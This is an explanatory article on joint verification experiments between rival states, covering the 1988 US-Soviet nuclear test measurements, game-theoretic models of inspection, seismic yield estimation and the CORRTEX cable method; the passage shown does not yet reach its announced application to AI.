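# Joint verification experiments between rival states, and their use for advanced AI

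## What a joint verification experiment is

In January 1988 a delegation of Soviet nuclear specialists visited the Nevada Test Site, where the United States tested nuclear weapons underground. Photographs in *JVE at Nevada Test Site*, an online archive from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, show the Soviet and American flags flying together from the top of a drill rig. Scientists from both countries measured a nuclear explosion in Nevada that August and another in September at the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan.

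The two governments named this project the Joint Verification Experiment. In general use, the term covers any trial in which two or more parties together test a way of checking a claim, before or alongside a binding agreement. The parties are often rivals and the claim usually concerns a weapon, so the trial should show both that the check works and that it does not reveal the weapon's secrets. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, a disagreement over how to check that limit then held up ratification, until the two sides decided to let their weapons scientists try the competing methods on real explosions.

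### Verification, monitoring and the parties

Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, defines verification as the process that one country uses to assess whether another is complying with an arms control agreement. Monitoring, which means gathering data by satellite, radar, sensor or visiting team, is only one part of that process. The wording of the treaty comes first and determines what there is to look for. After monitoring, the country analyzes the data, evaluates whether the other side has complied, and responds if it has not. Woolf calls the evaluation essentially political, because the data always leave some uncertainty and somebody has to decide whether it is tolerable. The United States has therefore not required certainty, and has deemed a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it was confident of detecting a militarily significant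 violation in time to respond.

The host is the party whose weapon, site or data center is being examined, and the inspector is the party that checks it. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes how their interests differ. The inspector wants enough information to judge whether the host is keeping its obligations, and assurance that nobody has tampered with the instruments or the data. The host wants the inspector to learn that much and nothing more, and will not let unfamiliar equipment near a warhead until its own people are satisfied that the equipment is safe. In 1988 the two countries took turns in these roles, which gave each a reason not to ask for anything it would refuse to grant.

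A claim here is a statement exact enough for a measurement to support or refute. "This explosion was below 150 kilotons" is a claim, but "the Soviet Union tests responsibly" is too vague to be one. A claim can also be negative. *Summary of the Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig, 2023) describes how the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research and its Swiss partners tried out procedures in March 2023 for confirming that a storage site held no nuclear weapons.

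### The trade-off between transparency and security

A measurement that reassures the inspector may also reveal information about the host's forces. A team that searches a military base for banned missiles also learns the layout of the base, which would help in planning an attack on it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this trade-off between reassurance and exposure is the main reason rivals keep arming when a deal would leave both better off.

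Their argument runs through a model of two states. State B can spend a sum *k* in each period on a secret attempt to arm, and the attempt succeeds with probability λ. State A watches. While B keeps its territory closed, A has only spies and satellites, and detects an attempt with probability τ. A deal without inspections is possible exactly when

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k + \delta\lambda\,(W - V)$$

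Here *S* is the value the deal saves by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, which is also the most A can offer B for complying. *W* is what B could expect from a conflict once it had armed, *V* is what B gets if the deal collapses, and δ discounts future payoffs. The left side is the reward B stands to lose, weighted by the chance that A finds out. The right side is what B expects to gain by cheating, minus the cost.

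With invented numbers, if λ is 0.1 and τ is 0.2, A finds out with probability 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.28. λ counts toward the total because a successful attempt comes to light anyway. If inspectors raise τ to 0.8, the probability rises to 0.82, and the threat of losing the reward carries nearly three times as much weight.

Despite this benefit of inspections, arms control is uncommon because what the inspectors see may also improve A's prospects in a conflict and worsen B's. If the shift is large enough, A does better by taking the information and breaking the deal, and B, who can foresee this, refuses to let inspectors in. A deal can work only if the minimum access needed to deter cheating is no greater than the maximum the host can allow without endangering its security.

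Coe and Vaynman find the pattern in three periods that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. In their reading, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use them to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful limits of that era covered large warships, which a rival could count by espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered only weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

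*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that improved instruments can make an agreement harder to reach, because a technology that helps a monitor may help a spy just as much. The difficulty depends on how much a measurement reveals beyond the claim being checked. Woolf distinguishes verification value from intelligence value, since the facts needed to judge compliance are often narrower than the facts an intelligence service would like to have. Negotiators try to limit inspections to what verification needs by writing the rules on the principle, as Mayhew and colleagues put it, that everything not explicitly allowed is banned.

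Much of the historical evidence for the trade-off concerns what governments feared inspections would reveal. Some of those fears were surely justified, but a government that has never seen the inspector's instrument at work has to guess how much it would reveal, and has every reason to guess high. A joint experiment lets the host examine data from an actual instrument before it commits to anything. The experiment cannot remove the trade-off, but it can show whether the host overestimated it for a particular measurement.

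### How an experiment differs from other checks

There are two kinds of nuclear verification, and Panda (2026) complains in *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay written with James McKeon, that people who borrow nuclear analogies for AI tend to switch between them. In the first, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks within states that civilian nuclear programs remain civilian, and tries to detect in good time any diversion of material that could be used in a bomb. The second is arms control, in which states check each other's compliance with agreed limits. Mayhew and colleagues note that confidentiality in the IAEA's civilian work mostly protects intellectual property, such as the design of a plant's processes, while arms control involves sensitive information about the design and location of weapons.

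Joint verification experiments belong mainly to arms control, but not exclusively. They are necessary because the object being inspected is secret, whoever the inspectors are. In the 1990s, for example, the United States and Russia considered letting the IAEA check plutonium from their weapons programs, and the agency's inspectors also needed a method that would hide what they were measuring.

A joint verification experiment tests a monitoring method, whereas a treaty inspection uses an agreed method to check the host's conduct. The IAEA's *Text of the Joint USSR-USA Statement Following the Summit Meeting in Moscow* (1988) includes an example of each. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev brought into force the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which inspectors would visit missile bases to catch violations. They also welcomed the signing of the agreement on the Joint Verification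 Experiment, in which nobody was looking for violations. The Nevada explosion's only purpose was to demonstrate the monitoring equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. Failure does much less damage in an experiment than in an inspection, because an odd reading is a finding about the instrument rather than the start of a dispute about cheating.

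Remote monitoring requires no visit, because satellites and listening stations work from outside the host's territory. Woolf notes that the United States and Russia would run them even without a treaty. The monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a global ban on nuclear tests that has yet to enter into force, is also entirely remote. A joint experiment, by contrast, needs the host's active help, even when it tests a remote method, because the host may have to supply facts that outsiders lack. Before the 1988 explosions, for example, each country gave the other data on five of its past tests to help calibrate the other's seismic estimates.

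Confidence-building measures are voluntary, non-binding steps by which rivals communicate better or disclose more about their forces. War on the Rocks (2026) lists the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, their 1972 agreement on avoiding incidents at sea, and the AI dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026. None of the plans for that dialogue includes verification. An experiment is also voluntary and may build confidence. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, later called the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists the main result. Such recollections deserve some weight, but an experiment differs from a measure like a hotline because it includes a measurement that can give a wrong answer, and the agreement that follows need not depend on friendships between the participants.

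### Three kinds of experiment

Experiments differ in what they measure. Some measure a real weapon or nuclear test. This rules out the objection that the method works only on stand-ins, but it exposes what the host most wants to protect.

Other experiments test a device on a secret object. The inspector does not see the object or the raw reading, only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether the object contains weapons-grade plutonium. The hard part is persuading the inspector to trust that answer without seeing the reading behind it.

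A rehearsal uses stand-ins for real weapons. Teams play host and inspector at a mock or borrowed site, often with real detectors, and work through the access rules and paperwork. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington research group, describes a 2019 exercise in which surrogate radioactive sources replaced the material of a warhead. Stand-ins allow countries without nuclear weapons to take part, and they make mistakes harmless. However, participants learn little about how a detector would perform on a real warhead. Many rehearsals have also taken place among friendly governments, so they don't show how well the same procedures would work between enemies.

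The main cases between 1986 and 2022 are these:

- 1986: American scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences began joint seismic monitoring near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.
- August and September 1988: the United States and the Soviet Union measured one nuclear explosion at each other's test site.
- July 5, 1989: American and Soviet scientists measured the radiation from a warhead aboard the Soviet ship *Slava*, as Fetter and von Hippel (1990), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, report.
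- 1989: the two governments signed the *Agreement Regarding A Bilateral Verification Experiment and Data Exchange* (1989), which applied the approach to chemical weapons.
- 1996 to 2002: the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed a system for checking weapons plutonium behind a barrier, under the name Trilateral Initiative.
- 2007 to 2015: Britain and Norway practiced admitting inspectors to sensitive sites, including a June 2009 visit in Norway that the UK-Norway Initiative (2012) describes.
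- 2015 to 2019: Britain, the United States, Norway and Sweden ran exercises on warhead dismantlement as the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership.
- September 2019 and April 2022: France and Germany led two rehearsals of inspections during the dismantling of a warhead, which Hiroshima for Peace records under the name NuDiVe.

### Four things an experiment can test

Mayhew and colleagues say any verification system should be feasible, effective and acceptable to all parties. For an experiment, it helps to list protection of secrets separately because hosts care about it so much. The four tests are then whether the method is accurate, whether it reveals secrets, whether people can carry it out, and whether both governments accept the result.

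A method is accurate if its reading is close enough to the truth to settle the claim. The accuracy needed depends on the claim, so a method too inaccurate to check one limit may be good enough to check another. To test accuracy, the parties need something to compare the reading with. In 1988 each side tried both of the rival methods on the same explosions, so that neither had to trust the other's figure.

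The host worries about leakage. In 1987 Soviet officials agreed to reconsider their opposition to on-site checks of nuclear tests if somebody could demonstrate a "non-intrusive" method, meaning one that would reveal the power of a bomb but nothing about its construction or composition. Leakage is harder to test than accuracy. The host can examine every number the inspector takes home, but it must also anticipate what an analyst might infer from those numbers years later, and no single trial can rule out such inferences.

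A design on paper can easily overlook the practical question of whether people can carry out the method. Someone has to drill the hole, fly in the equipment and keep two crews that distrust each other on schedule. The agreement for the 1988 experiment ran to 105 pages. The method the American government preferred brought foreigners into a secret site, and Troy Wade, the American official in charge of the weapons program, told the Los Angeles Times that it was also expensive, time-consuming and generally bothersome.

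Governments must also decide whether to accept a verification method, and scientists cannot make that decision for them. According to the White House statement of August 17, 1988 (Reagan Library 1988), the United States hoped to give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept routine American use of CORRTEX, a technique that gauges an explosion from the shock wave in the surrounding rock. A method can do well on the technical tests and still not win acceptance. The Trilateral Initiative produced a working approach for plutonium, but it lost political momentum while the parties were still unsure how inspectors could trust the equipment. Acceptance can also be temporary. Mayhew and colleagues observe that an error of 10 percent matters far more in an arsenal of 100 warheads than in one of 4,000, so governments that are content with a method today may want a stricter one after they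 have disarmed further.

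## Agreeing on the disputed claim and the accuracy needed

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, and much of the argument was over how many on-site inspections to allow each year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would allow three, and the United States asked for seven. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, and, as War on the Rocks points out, neither came from a technical expert.

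The two sides bargained over the number of inspections. President Kennedy told Khrushchev in a letter of December 28, 1962 (American Presidency Project) that the United States had come down from between 12 and 20 inspections to between eight and ten, and had hoped for a similar move in return. Khrushchev thought the United States had already offered to accept fewer. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Soviet officials had two conversations with the American negotiator Arthur Dean, without an interpreter, and came away believing that Washington would settle for two to four. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten.

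The haggling over inspections rested on a measurable quantity, the number of tremors a year that seismologists would fail to identify. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, the American negotiator William Foster says that data from automatic stations on Soviet soil would help to reduce the number of unidentified events. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70 tremors a year stay unidentified, that one of them is a secret test, and that inspectors pick sites at random. Seven inspections would then have a 10 percent chance of finding the test, and three about 4 percent. If better stations cut the unidentified tremors to 30, three inspections would have a 10 percent chance.

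The two sides began this work that January, when they exchanged lists of seismic stations and figures for background noise over ten meetings, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The Soviet side then ended the talks. In July Khrushchev withdrew even the offer of three inspections, and the treaty the governments signed in August did not cover underground tests.

### The charge that Soviet tests were too large

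The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, so seismologists now had to estimate how large an explosion was. In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the limit.

That charge depended on a conversion from the size of a seismic wave to the size of a bomb. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, gives the relationship for the part of the Kazakhstan test site where the largest tests took place:

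$$m_b = 4.48 + 0.79\,\log_{10} Y$$

Here *Y* is the yield in kilotons and *m*<sub>b</sub> is the magnitude of the waves that travel through the deep earth. A 150-kiloton explosion registers about 6.2 in Kazakhstan but would register about 5.85 in Nevada. The rock beneath the Nevada site is hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the energy, while the old, cold rock under Kazakhstan transmits it strongly. American analysts had worked out their conversion from magnitude to yield mainly from Nevada tests, so applying it unchanged to a Soviet test that registered 6.2 would give a yield of about 420 kilotons.

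The US government did apply a correction, and had raised it several times over a decade as panels of seismologists recommended. The dispute was over whether the correction was large enough, and small differences in it had a large effect on yield estimates. If the true correction is 0.35 magnitude units and an analyst uses 0.30, a lawful test of 150 kilotons is estimated at about 174 kilotons.

The seismologists' case for a larger correction rested on physical evidence rather than trust in Moscow. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes several independent signs of hot rock under Nevada, including unusual heat flow at the surface. It also compares deep waves with surface waves, which largely bypass the hot zone. With both kinds of wave and a correction of 0.35, the estimated yields of the six largest tests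 in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986 averaged about 150 kilotons. Depending on how analysts made the estimate, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could come out above the limit. But the same methods put roughly as many American tests above it, so the Soviet figures do not prove cheating.

Later evidence favored the seismologists. By 1991 Soviet scientists had published the yields of some older tests, which fell close to a line that Sykes had fitted without them. He estimated that five tests between 1976 and mid-1988 had exceeded 150 kilotons, with yields of 157 to 170, but judged all five consistent with compliance. Sykes, who had argued this side of the dispute for years, conceded that his method still could not rule out an excess of 10 percent, though a test above about 190 kilotons would have stood out.

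### Why each side had a favorite instrument

From 1983 the Reagan administration pressed for routine use of CORRTEX, which estimates an explosion's yield by timing the crushing of a nearby cable. The State Department put the uncertainty of existing seismic estimates at a factor of two and expected CORRTEX to achieve a factor of 1.3 at the Soviet site. In *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, Lamb (1988), a physicist at the University of Illinois, found a much smaller gap, because the best seismic methods could already reach 1.5 or 1.6 from outside the Soviet Union and should reach 1.3 once the test site was calibrated. He also rejected the claim, common in congressional hearings, that CORRTEX was "direct" while seismology was not, since both infer the yield from a signal that has passed through rock and both can be biased.

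Accuracy was only part of the disagreement. Moscow wanted a ban on all tests, which CORRTEX could not help verify. It needs advance notice, a cable within meters of the bomb and a foreign crew at the test site for about ten weeks, and nobody planning a secret test will provide these. It was also unreliable for yields below several tens of kilotons. Seismic stations can monitor for explosions anywhere. Washington considered continued testing necessary and wanted better checks on the existing limit. Each government therefore preferred the instrument that suited the treaty it wanted, and showing that one instrument was slightly more accurate would not have settled the disagreement.

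### What a factor of two means

An uncertainty of a factor of two at 95 percent confidence means that 95 readings in 100 fall between half and twice the true yield. A test of exactly 150 kilotons will therefore usually give a reading between 75 and 300 kilotons. In early 1987 a Pentagon official described this to the Senate in more alarming terms, saying that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability," have a yield as high as 300.

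The Office of Technology Assessment called such statements misleading because they suggest that the Soviet Union could test at twice the limit and expect not to be caught. Only 5 percent of readings fall outside the range, and half of those are too high. A 300-kiloton test therefore has a one in 40 chance of being measured at or below the 150-kiloton limit. The chance that two such tests would both be measured that low is one in 1,600, and for three it is one in 64,000.

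Other cases follow from the same assumption, which is that the errors form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If *F* is the uncertainty factor and *Y* the true yield, then

$$P(\text{reading} \le 150) = \Phi\!\left(-1.96\,\frac{\ln(Y/150)}{\ln F}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The table applies this to the methods on offer in 1988. All yields are in kilotons.

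| Uncertainty factor | Method | Usual readings of a true 150 | True yield that reads 150 or less one time in 4 | True yield that reads 150 or less one time in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Seismic, by the State Department's figure | 75–300 | 190 | 300 |
| 1.5 | Best seismic methods, site not calibrated | 100–225 | 172 | 225 |
| 1.3 | CORRTEX, or seismic after calibration | 115–195 | 164 | 195 |

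With a measurement uncertainty of a factor of two, a 190-kiloton test has a one-in-four chance of passing as compliant. Reducing the uncertainty to a factor of 1.3 lowers that yield to 164 kilotons. Lamb could find no official explanation of why the United States needed this improvement. In 1974 American officials had thought a factor of two adequate, and they were using 90 percent confidence, which makes it closer to a factor of 2.5 by the later convention. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, many people suspected that 1.3 became the standard because CORRTEX could achieve it. Lamb worried that the public would then see 1.3 as a requirement for every later limit, including limits where a much larger error would do no harm.

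### False alarms, missed violations and bias

Avoiding false accusations is a better argument for precision than catching cheats. If a country tests at exactly the 150-kiloton limit, about half of the unbiased readings will be above 150, however good the instrument. An inspector who protests at every reading above 150 will therefore accuse an innocent host about half the time. The Office of Technology Assessment compares this to enforcing a speed limit, where police do not ticket a driver whom the radar clocks at 58.7 miles an hour in a 55 zone. By that standard, an inspector would need a reading of about 180 to 190 kilotons to conclude that a violation had probably occurred.

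Suppose the inspector sets the alarm at 190 kilotons. With an uncertainty factor of two, a lawful 150-kiloton test triggers it one time in four, and a 225-kiloton violation fails to trigger it about one time in three. Raising the alarm level reduces false alarms but lets more violations through. A more precise instrument reduces both errors. With a factor of 1.3, false alarms fall to about one in 26 and missed violations to one in ten. The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of tests. Across 20 lawful tests at the limit, the chance that at least one reads 225 kilotons or more is 92 percent with a factor of two and about 2 percent with a factor of 1.3.

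All these figures assume that the errors are random and independent. That reasonably describes noise at the seismic stations, but a wrong correction for geology shifts the estimates for every test at the site in the same direction. If analysts were underestimating Soviet yields by a fixed proportion, two 300-kiloton tests could both look lawful, and the figure of one in 1,600 would be worthless. Averaging 25 readings, each uncertain by a factor of two, reduces the random error to a factor of about 1.15 but does not reduce the bias.

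A country can plan its cheating around a bias that it knows is in its favor, but not around random error, because a 300-kiloton test is as likely to be measured at 450 kilotons as at 200. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore concludes that random error gives no opportunity for cheating. This is slightly too strong, because the Office concedes in the same study that a country might risk one or two tests just over the limit and call them accidents. The two governments had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them. Bias was still the more serious problem, and the recognized remedy was to set off explosions of known size near the Soviet test site and see what the seismometers recorded.

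### Private scientists go first

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences, which the Soviet government directed, took the first step on the ground before either government did so itself. In May 1986 they signed an agreement to demonstrate seismic verification from inside the country being monitored, as NRDC physicist Cochran (1987) described it in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*. They planned three stations near the Kazakhstan test site and three near the one in Nevada. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* reports that American university scientists had the first Soviet station in place by July 9.

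The stations recorded background noise, earthquakes and how well the local rock carried high-frequency waves, which earlier monitoring from abroad had used little. Soviet crews also fired chemical explosions of known size for calibration. A recording made 255 kilometers away clearly shows a blast of 0.01 kilotons, or ten tons of TNT, even though waves from a large earthquake south of New Zealand were arriving at about the same time. In September 1987 fourteen American scientists joined their Soviet colleagues near the site to fire three more large charges. The Black Rock Desert Wiki's *1988 Nuclear Verification Experiment* records that ten tons of TNT were set off under the Black Rock Desert in Nevada in April 1988.

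In its first months, the project had no nuclear test to measure because the Soviet Union had suspended testing from August 1985 to February 1987. American officials also refused to let the Soviet scientists visit the equipment sites in Nevada, saying the scientists did not represent their government, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. One scientist on the project said he strongly suspected the Soviets of having motives other than science, but that this did not prevent a useful experiment (Los Angeles Times, *Seismology Experts*).

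The chemical explosions were also limited by their size, since a 150-kiloton test is 15,000 times as powerful as a ten-ton charge. The small blasts could improve estimates of the geological correction by showing how efficiently waves traveled from the site, but they could not establish how large a seismic signal a 150-kiloton explosion there would produce. Seismologists also disagreed about how well the results from a few stations would apply to the rest of the Soviet Union.

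The project's political effect is harder to judge. In *Советско-американский проект*, a Russian history of the project, Amramina and Pilipenko conclude that non-governmental organizations can achieve what politicians cannot. The sequence of events fits that view but doesn't prove it. In April 1987, nine months after the first station opened, the Soviet government proposed experiments at both countries' test sites, and by July it was inviting American scientists to measure Soviet tests with CORRTEX as well as seismic methods. Mikhail Gorbachev's government may have been moving toward these offers anyway. The project did establish that American instruments could operate within 125 miles of the main Soviet test site, which until then had been speculation.

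### Turning a quarrel into a test

The yield dispute suggests an order of work for rivals who want to settle a similar argument by experiment.

1. State the claim so that a measurement can refute it. The claim that actually divided the experts was narrower than whether a test had exceeded 150 kilotons. It was that an explosion in Kazakhstan registers about 0.35 magnitude units higher than the same explosion in Nevada.

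2. Decide what accuracy matters militarily before choosing the instrument. This means naming the smallest violation that would give the cheat a real advantage. If a 165-kiloton test would teach weapon designers little that a 150-kiloton test would not, there is no security reason to insist on detecting it. If the worry starts at 225 kilotons, a factor of 1.5 already gives a single test only one chance in 40 of passing as lawful.

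3. Agree on the errors each side can live with. The inspector cares most about missed violations and the host about false accusations, so both rates belong in the agreement, along with the reading that triggers a complaint. The parties should work out the rates for a whole year of tests, since a false-alarm rate that looks tolerable for one test may guarantee an accusation over 20.

4. Write down in advance what result would change each side's mind. Washington might have undertaken to stop asking for cables at every large test if corrected seismic estimates came within a factor of 1.3 of an independent figure on several explosions. Moscow might have undertaken to accept the cables if they did not. Such a bargain needs a yardstick that both sides trust, for explosions near the limit, and ten tons of TNT could not supply one. That would take a nuclear explosion, with both sides' instruments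 in the ground beside it.

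## Measuring a nuclear test at the rival's site: the 1988 experiment

On December 9, 1987, during a summit in Washington, Secretary of State George Shultz and Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed a joint statement agreeing to set off such explosions. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported that each side would measure one or two nuclear tests of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's site, with CORRTEX or with seismometers. The Soviet government dropped its earlier objection that a cable hole a few yards from a bomb would let Americans spy on it. Under the statement, if the methods proved accurate, they would go into the verification rules for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and its companion, the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976, which covers blasts for purposes such as excavation.

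### Eight months of preparation

Each country sent 20 nuclear testing experts to the other's site in January 1988, according to Lamb. The American hosts ran the Nevada visit rather like a training course. According to captions in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies archive, the Soviet delegation watched workmen bundle cable on January 27 in a demonstration staged only for them, then toured a trailer full of CORRTEX instruments. Records of the visit in the National Archives include a CORRTEX briefing with a Russian translation, a security briefing and rules of conduct. Soviet specialists could therefore examine the CORRTEX recorder months before anyone used one to measure a Soviet test.

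Drilling began in March and Soviet technicians started work in Nevada in April, before the governments had signed an agreement on how to conduct the experiment. Shultz and Shevardnadze signed it at the Moscow summit at the end of May (the James Martin Center gives May 30, Lamb May 31). The agreement called for one explosion in each country. Each side could estimate the yield of both explosions from two cables, one in the emplacement hole that held the bomb and one in a "satellite hole" drilled beside it. Each side could also use records from distant seismic stations, five of its own and five of the other's.

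Judging the two methods required knowing the true yield. Moscow had first suggested that each country ship a nuclear charge to the other's test site, so that the visitors would know from their own bomb's design how large the explosion should be. Instead, each host exploded its own device, and the two sides agreed to treat the figure from the cable in the emplacement hole as the yield for the purposes of the experiment. The hydrodynamic method therefore supplied both one of the competing estimates and the standard for judging them. An error in the model of the rock could bias the readings from both cables in the same direction, and comparing them would not reveal it.

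The two sides then exchanged data on past tests on June 28. Each provided yields, geological information and recordings from the five designated stations for five large explosions between 1978 and 1987. The original rules for the 1974 treaty had provided for a smaller exchange of this kind once both countries ratified, so it came more than 12 years after the limit took effect (van der Vink and Paine 1993, *The Politics of Verification*). American crews also brought home rock cores from the Soviet site. Troy Wade, the American weapons official, told the Los Angeles Times that the United States had never before seen Soviet yields or Soviet geological data. The exchange was arguably more useful for calibrating seismic estimates than either of the experiment's two explosions, because it gave each side five data points for relating magnitude to yield.

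### Moving the equipment and firing the tests

CORRTEX needs a deep hole in a precise location, so the Americans had the heavier load to move. The Soviet side invited the Americans to drill the hole at Semipalatinsk with an American rig and to American standards. The rig they proposed weighed 110,000 pounds and could drill more than 6,000 feet down. According to the *JVE Airlift Fact Sheet* (1988), the first flight, a C-5 military transport with about 12 passengers, would leave Indian Springs, Nevada, on April 15, stop at Dover and Frankfurt, refuel in the air between them, and reach Semipalatinsk early on April 17.

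In July, Air Force crews loaded another 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment, including an 11-ton container for the recording instruments. The Los Angeles Times' *Air Force Jet Delivers Monitors to Soviet Site* cited a Soviet news agency report that one of the planes delivered 45 tons and left the country the same day. The Soviet team in Nevada had brought its own seismic recorders. That summer 45 Soviet personnel were working in Nevada, and the Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once* reported 34 American technicians at the Soviet site.

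The American explosion, code-named Kearsarge, took place on August 17, with the bomb 2,020 feet below the desert. According to reports, Soviet specialists recorded it with cables in both holes, and their own hydrodynamic system used a string of switches that the shock wave destroyed one after another. The Soviets also had their national seismic network and the nearby stations that the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences had installed. American teams made their own cable measurements, and the two sides exchanged data in Geneva on August 30.

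For the Soviet explosion, on September 14, the Americans planned to use CORRTEX in both holes and to collect readings from distant seismic stations. They chose not to record seismic waves at closer range, inside the Soviet Union. Lamb attributes this to Washington's strong advocacy of hydrodynamic methods. Van der Vink and Paine see a wider strategy of dismissing seismology as unproven while limiting the collection of data that might have proved it. Paine worked for the NRDC, so he was a party to the dispute. Still, the decision is hard to justify on technical grounds, because the experiment existed to compare the two methods and the Americans declined to collect some of the best evidence for seismology.

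### How CORRTEX turns a cable into a yield

CORRTEX is short for Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments. A large underground explosion creates a shock wave so strong that the surrounding rock briefly behaves like a fluid. The larger the explosion, the farther the wave travels in a given time, and CORRTEX tracks that distance over the first few thousandths of a second.

The crew first drills the satellite hole slightly deeper than the bomb, which usually sits about 650 meters down for a test near 150 kilotons. At that depth, the satellite hole must be no more than about 10 meters from the bomb's hole. The crew surveys both holes with laser or gyroscopic instruments, because even a small drift matters. It then lowers a coaxial cable into the satellite hole.

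A recorder at the surface then sends electrical pulses down the cable, as often as one every 10 microseconds. Each pulse travels to the end of the intact cable and reflects back. Once the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, so each pulse makes a shorter trip than the one before. The pulses travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so the recorder can convert the round-trip time into a length. It measures that time to within about half a billionth of a second, which locates the crushing point to within about 5 centimeters.

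Analysts turn the cable's length into the radius of the shock wave with Pythagoras's theorem. If *d* is the sideways distance between the bomb and the cable, *L*<sub>0</sub> the length of cable down to the point where the shock first crushes it, and *L*(*t*) the length remaining at time *t*, then

$$R(t) = \sqrt{d^2 + \left(L_0 - L(t)\right)^2}$$

The last step is to find the yield that best fits the measured radii. The Reagan administration proposed to use an equation called the Los Alamos Formula. With *R* in meters, *t* in milliseconds after the explosion and the yield *Y* in kilotons, Lamb gives it as

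$$R = 6.29\;Y^{1/3}\left(\frac{t}{Y^{1/3}}\right)^{0.475}$$

The formula does not include the type of rock, which makes it attractive for use in a foreign country. American scientists had noticed that, during one brief interval, the shock wave reached about the same radius at the same moment in all the rocks they knew, mostly silicates at the Nevada site. They fitted a curve to that interval. Nobody fully understood why the radii matched, and they were known to differ in some other kinds of rock. The formula's two constants also came from fitting past tests, and revisions to them had shifted estimated yields by tens of percent.

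### Why centimeters matter

Collecting the powers of *Y* shows how sensitive the method is. The yield appears once with the exponent 1/3 and once with −0.475/3, which together make 0.175:

$$R = 6.29\;Y^{0.175}\;t^{0.475} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Y = \left(\frac{R}{6.29\;t^{0.475}}\right)^{1/0.175}$$

At a fixed time, the yield varies as the radius to the power of about 5.7 (1/0.175), so an error of 1 percent in the radius changes the estimated yield by about 6 percent. At a fixed radius, the yield varies as time to the power −2.7, so an error of 1 percent in the time since the explosion changes the estimate by nearly 3 percent.

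The formula works between two times, 0.1 and 0.5 milliseconds, each multiplied by the cube root of the yield in kilotons. Analysts do not know the yield at first, so they guess it, fit the formula to the readings in the matching interval, and repeat with the new estimate until it stops changing. For 150 kilotons, the interval is 0.53 to 2.7 milliseconds, during which the shock wave expands from about 11 to 24 meters. Pulses every 10 microseconds give a little over 200 readings in that time. The table follows a 150-kiloton explosion past a cable 10 meters away.

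| Time after explosion (milliseconds) | Radius of shock wave (meters) | Cable crushed so far (meters) | Error in yield if the radius is 10 cm off (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 11.2 | 5.0 | 8 |
| 1.3 | 17.1 | 13.9 | 5 |
| 2.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 3.5 |

In the middle row, if the analysts put the shock wave at 18.1 meters when it was at 17.1, they will report 207 kilotons for a lawful test. If they put it at 16.1 meters, they will report 106. The electronics are unlikely to cause such a large error, since 5 centimeters changes the estimate by only 2 or 3 kilotons here. A survey error is more likely. If the satellite hole has drifted to 11 meters from the bomb and the survey still shows 10, the same reading gives 121 kilotons. A slack cable that wanders inside its hole makes the estimate too high, because the length of cable the shock crushes is greater than the distance it has traveled.

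The type of rock can also cause errors. Lamb applied the formula to data from an older cable technique, because all CORRTEX data were still classified. For a 62-kiloton explosion in granite, the average over the proper interval was very close to 62 kilotons. For a small explosion in alluvium, the loose sediment that fills Nevada's valleys, it was about 60 percent of the true yield. Choosing which readings to use also takes experience. When van der Vink and Paine averaged a longer stretch of data from the granite explosion, they got 110 kilotons.

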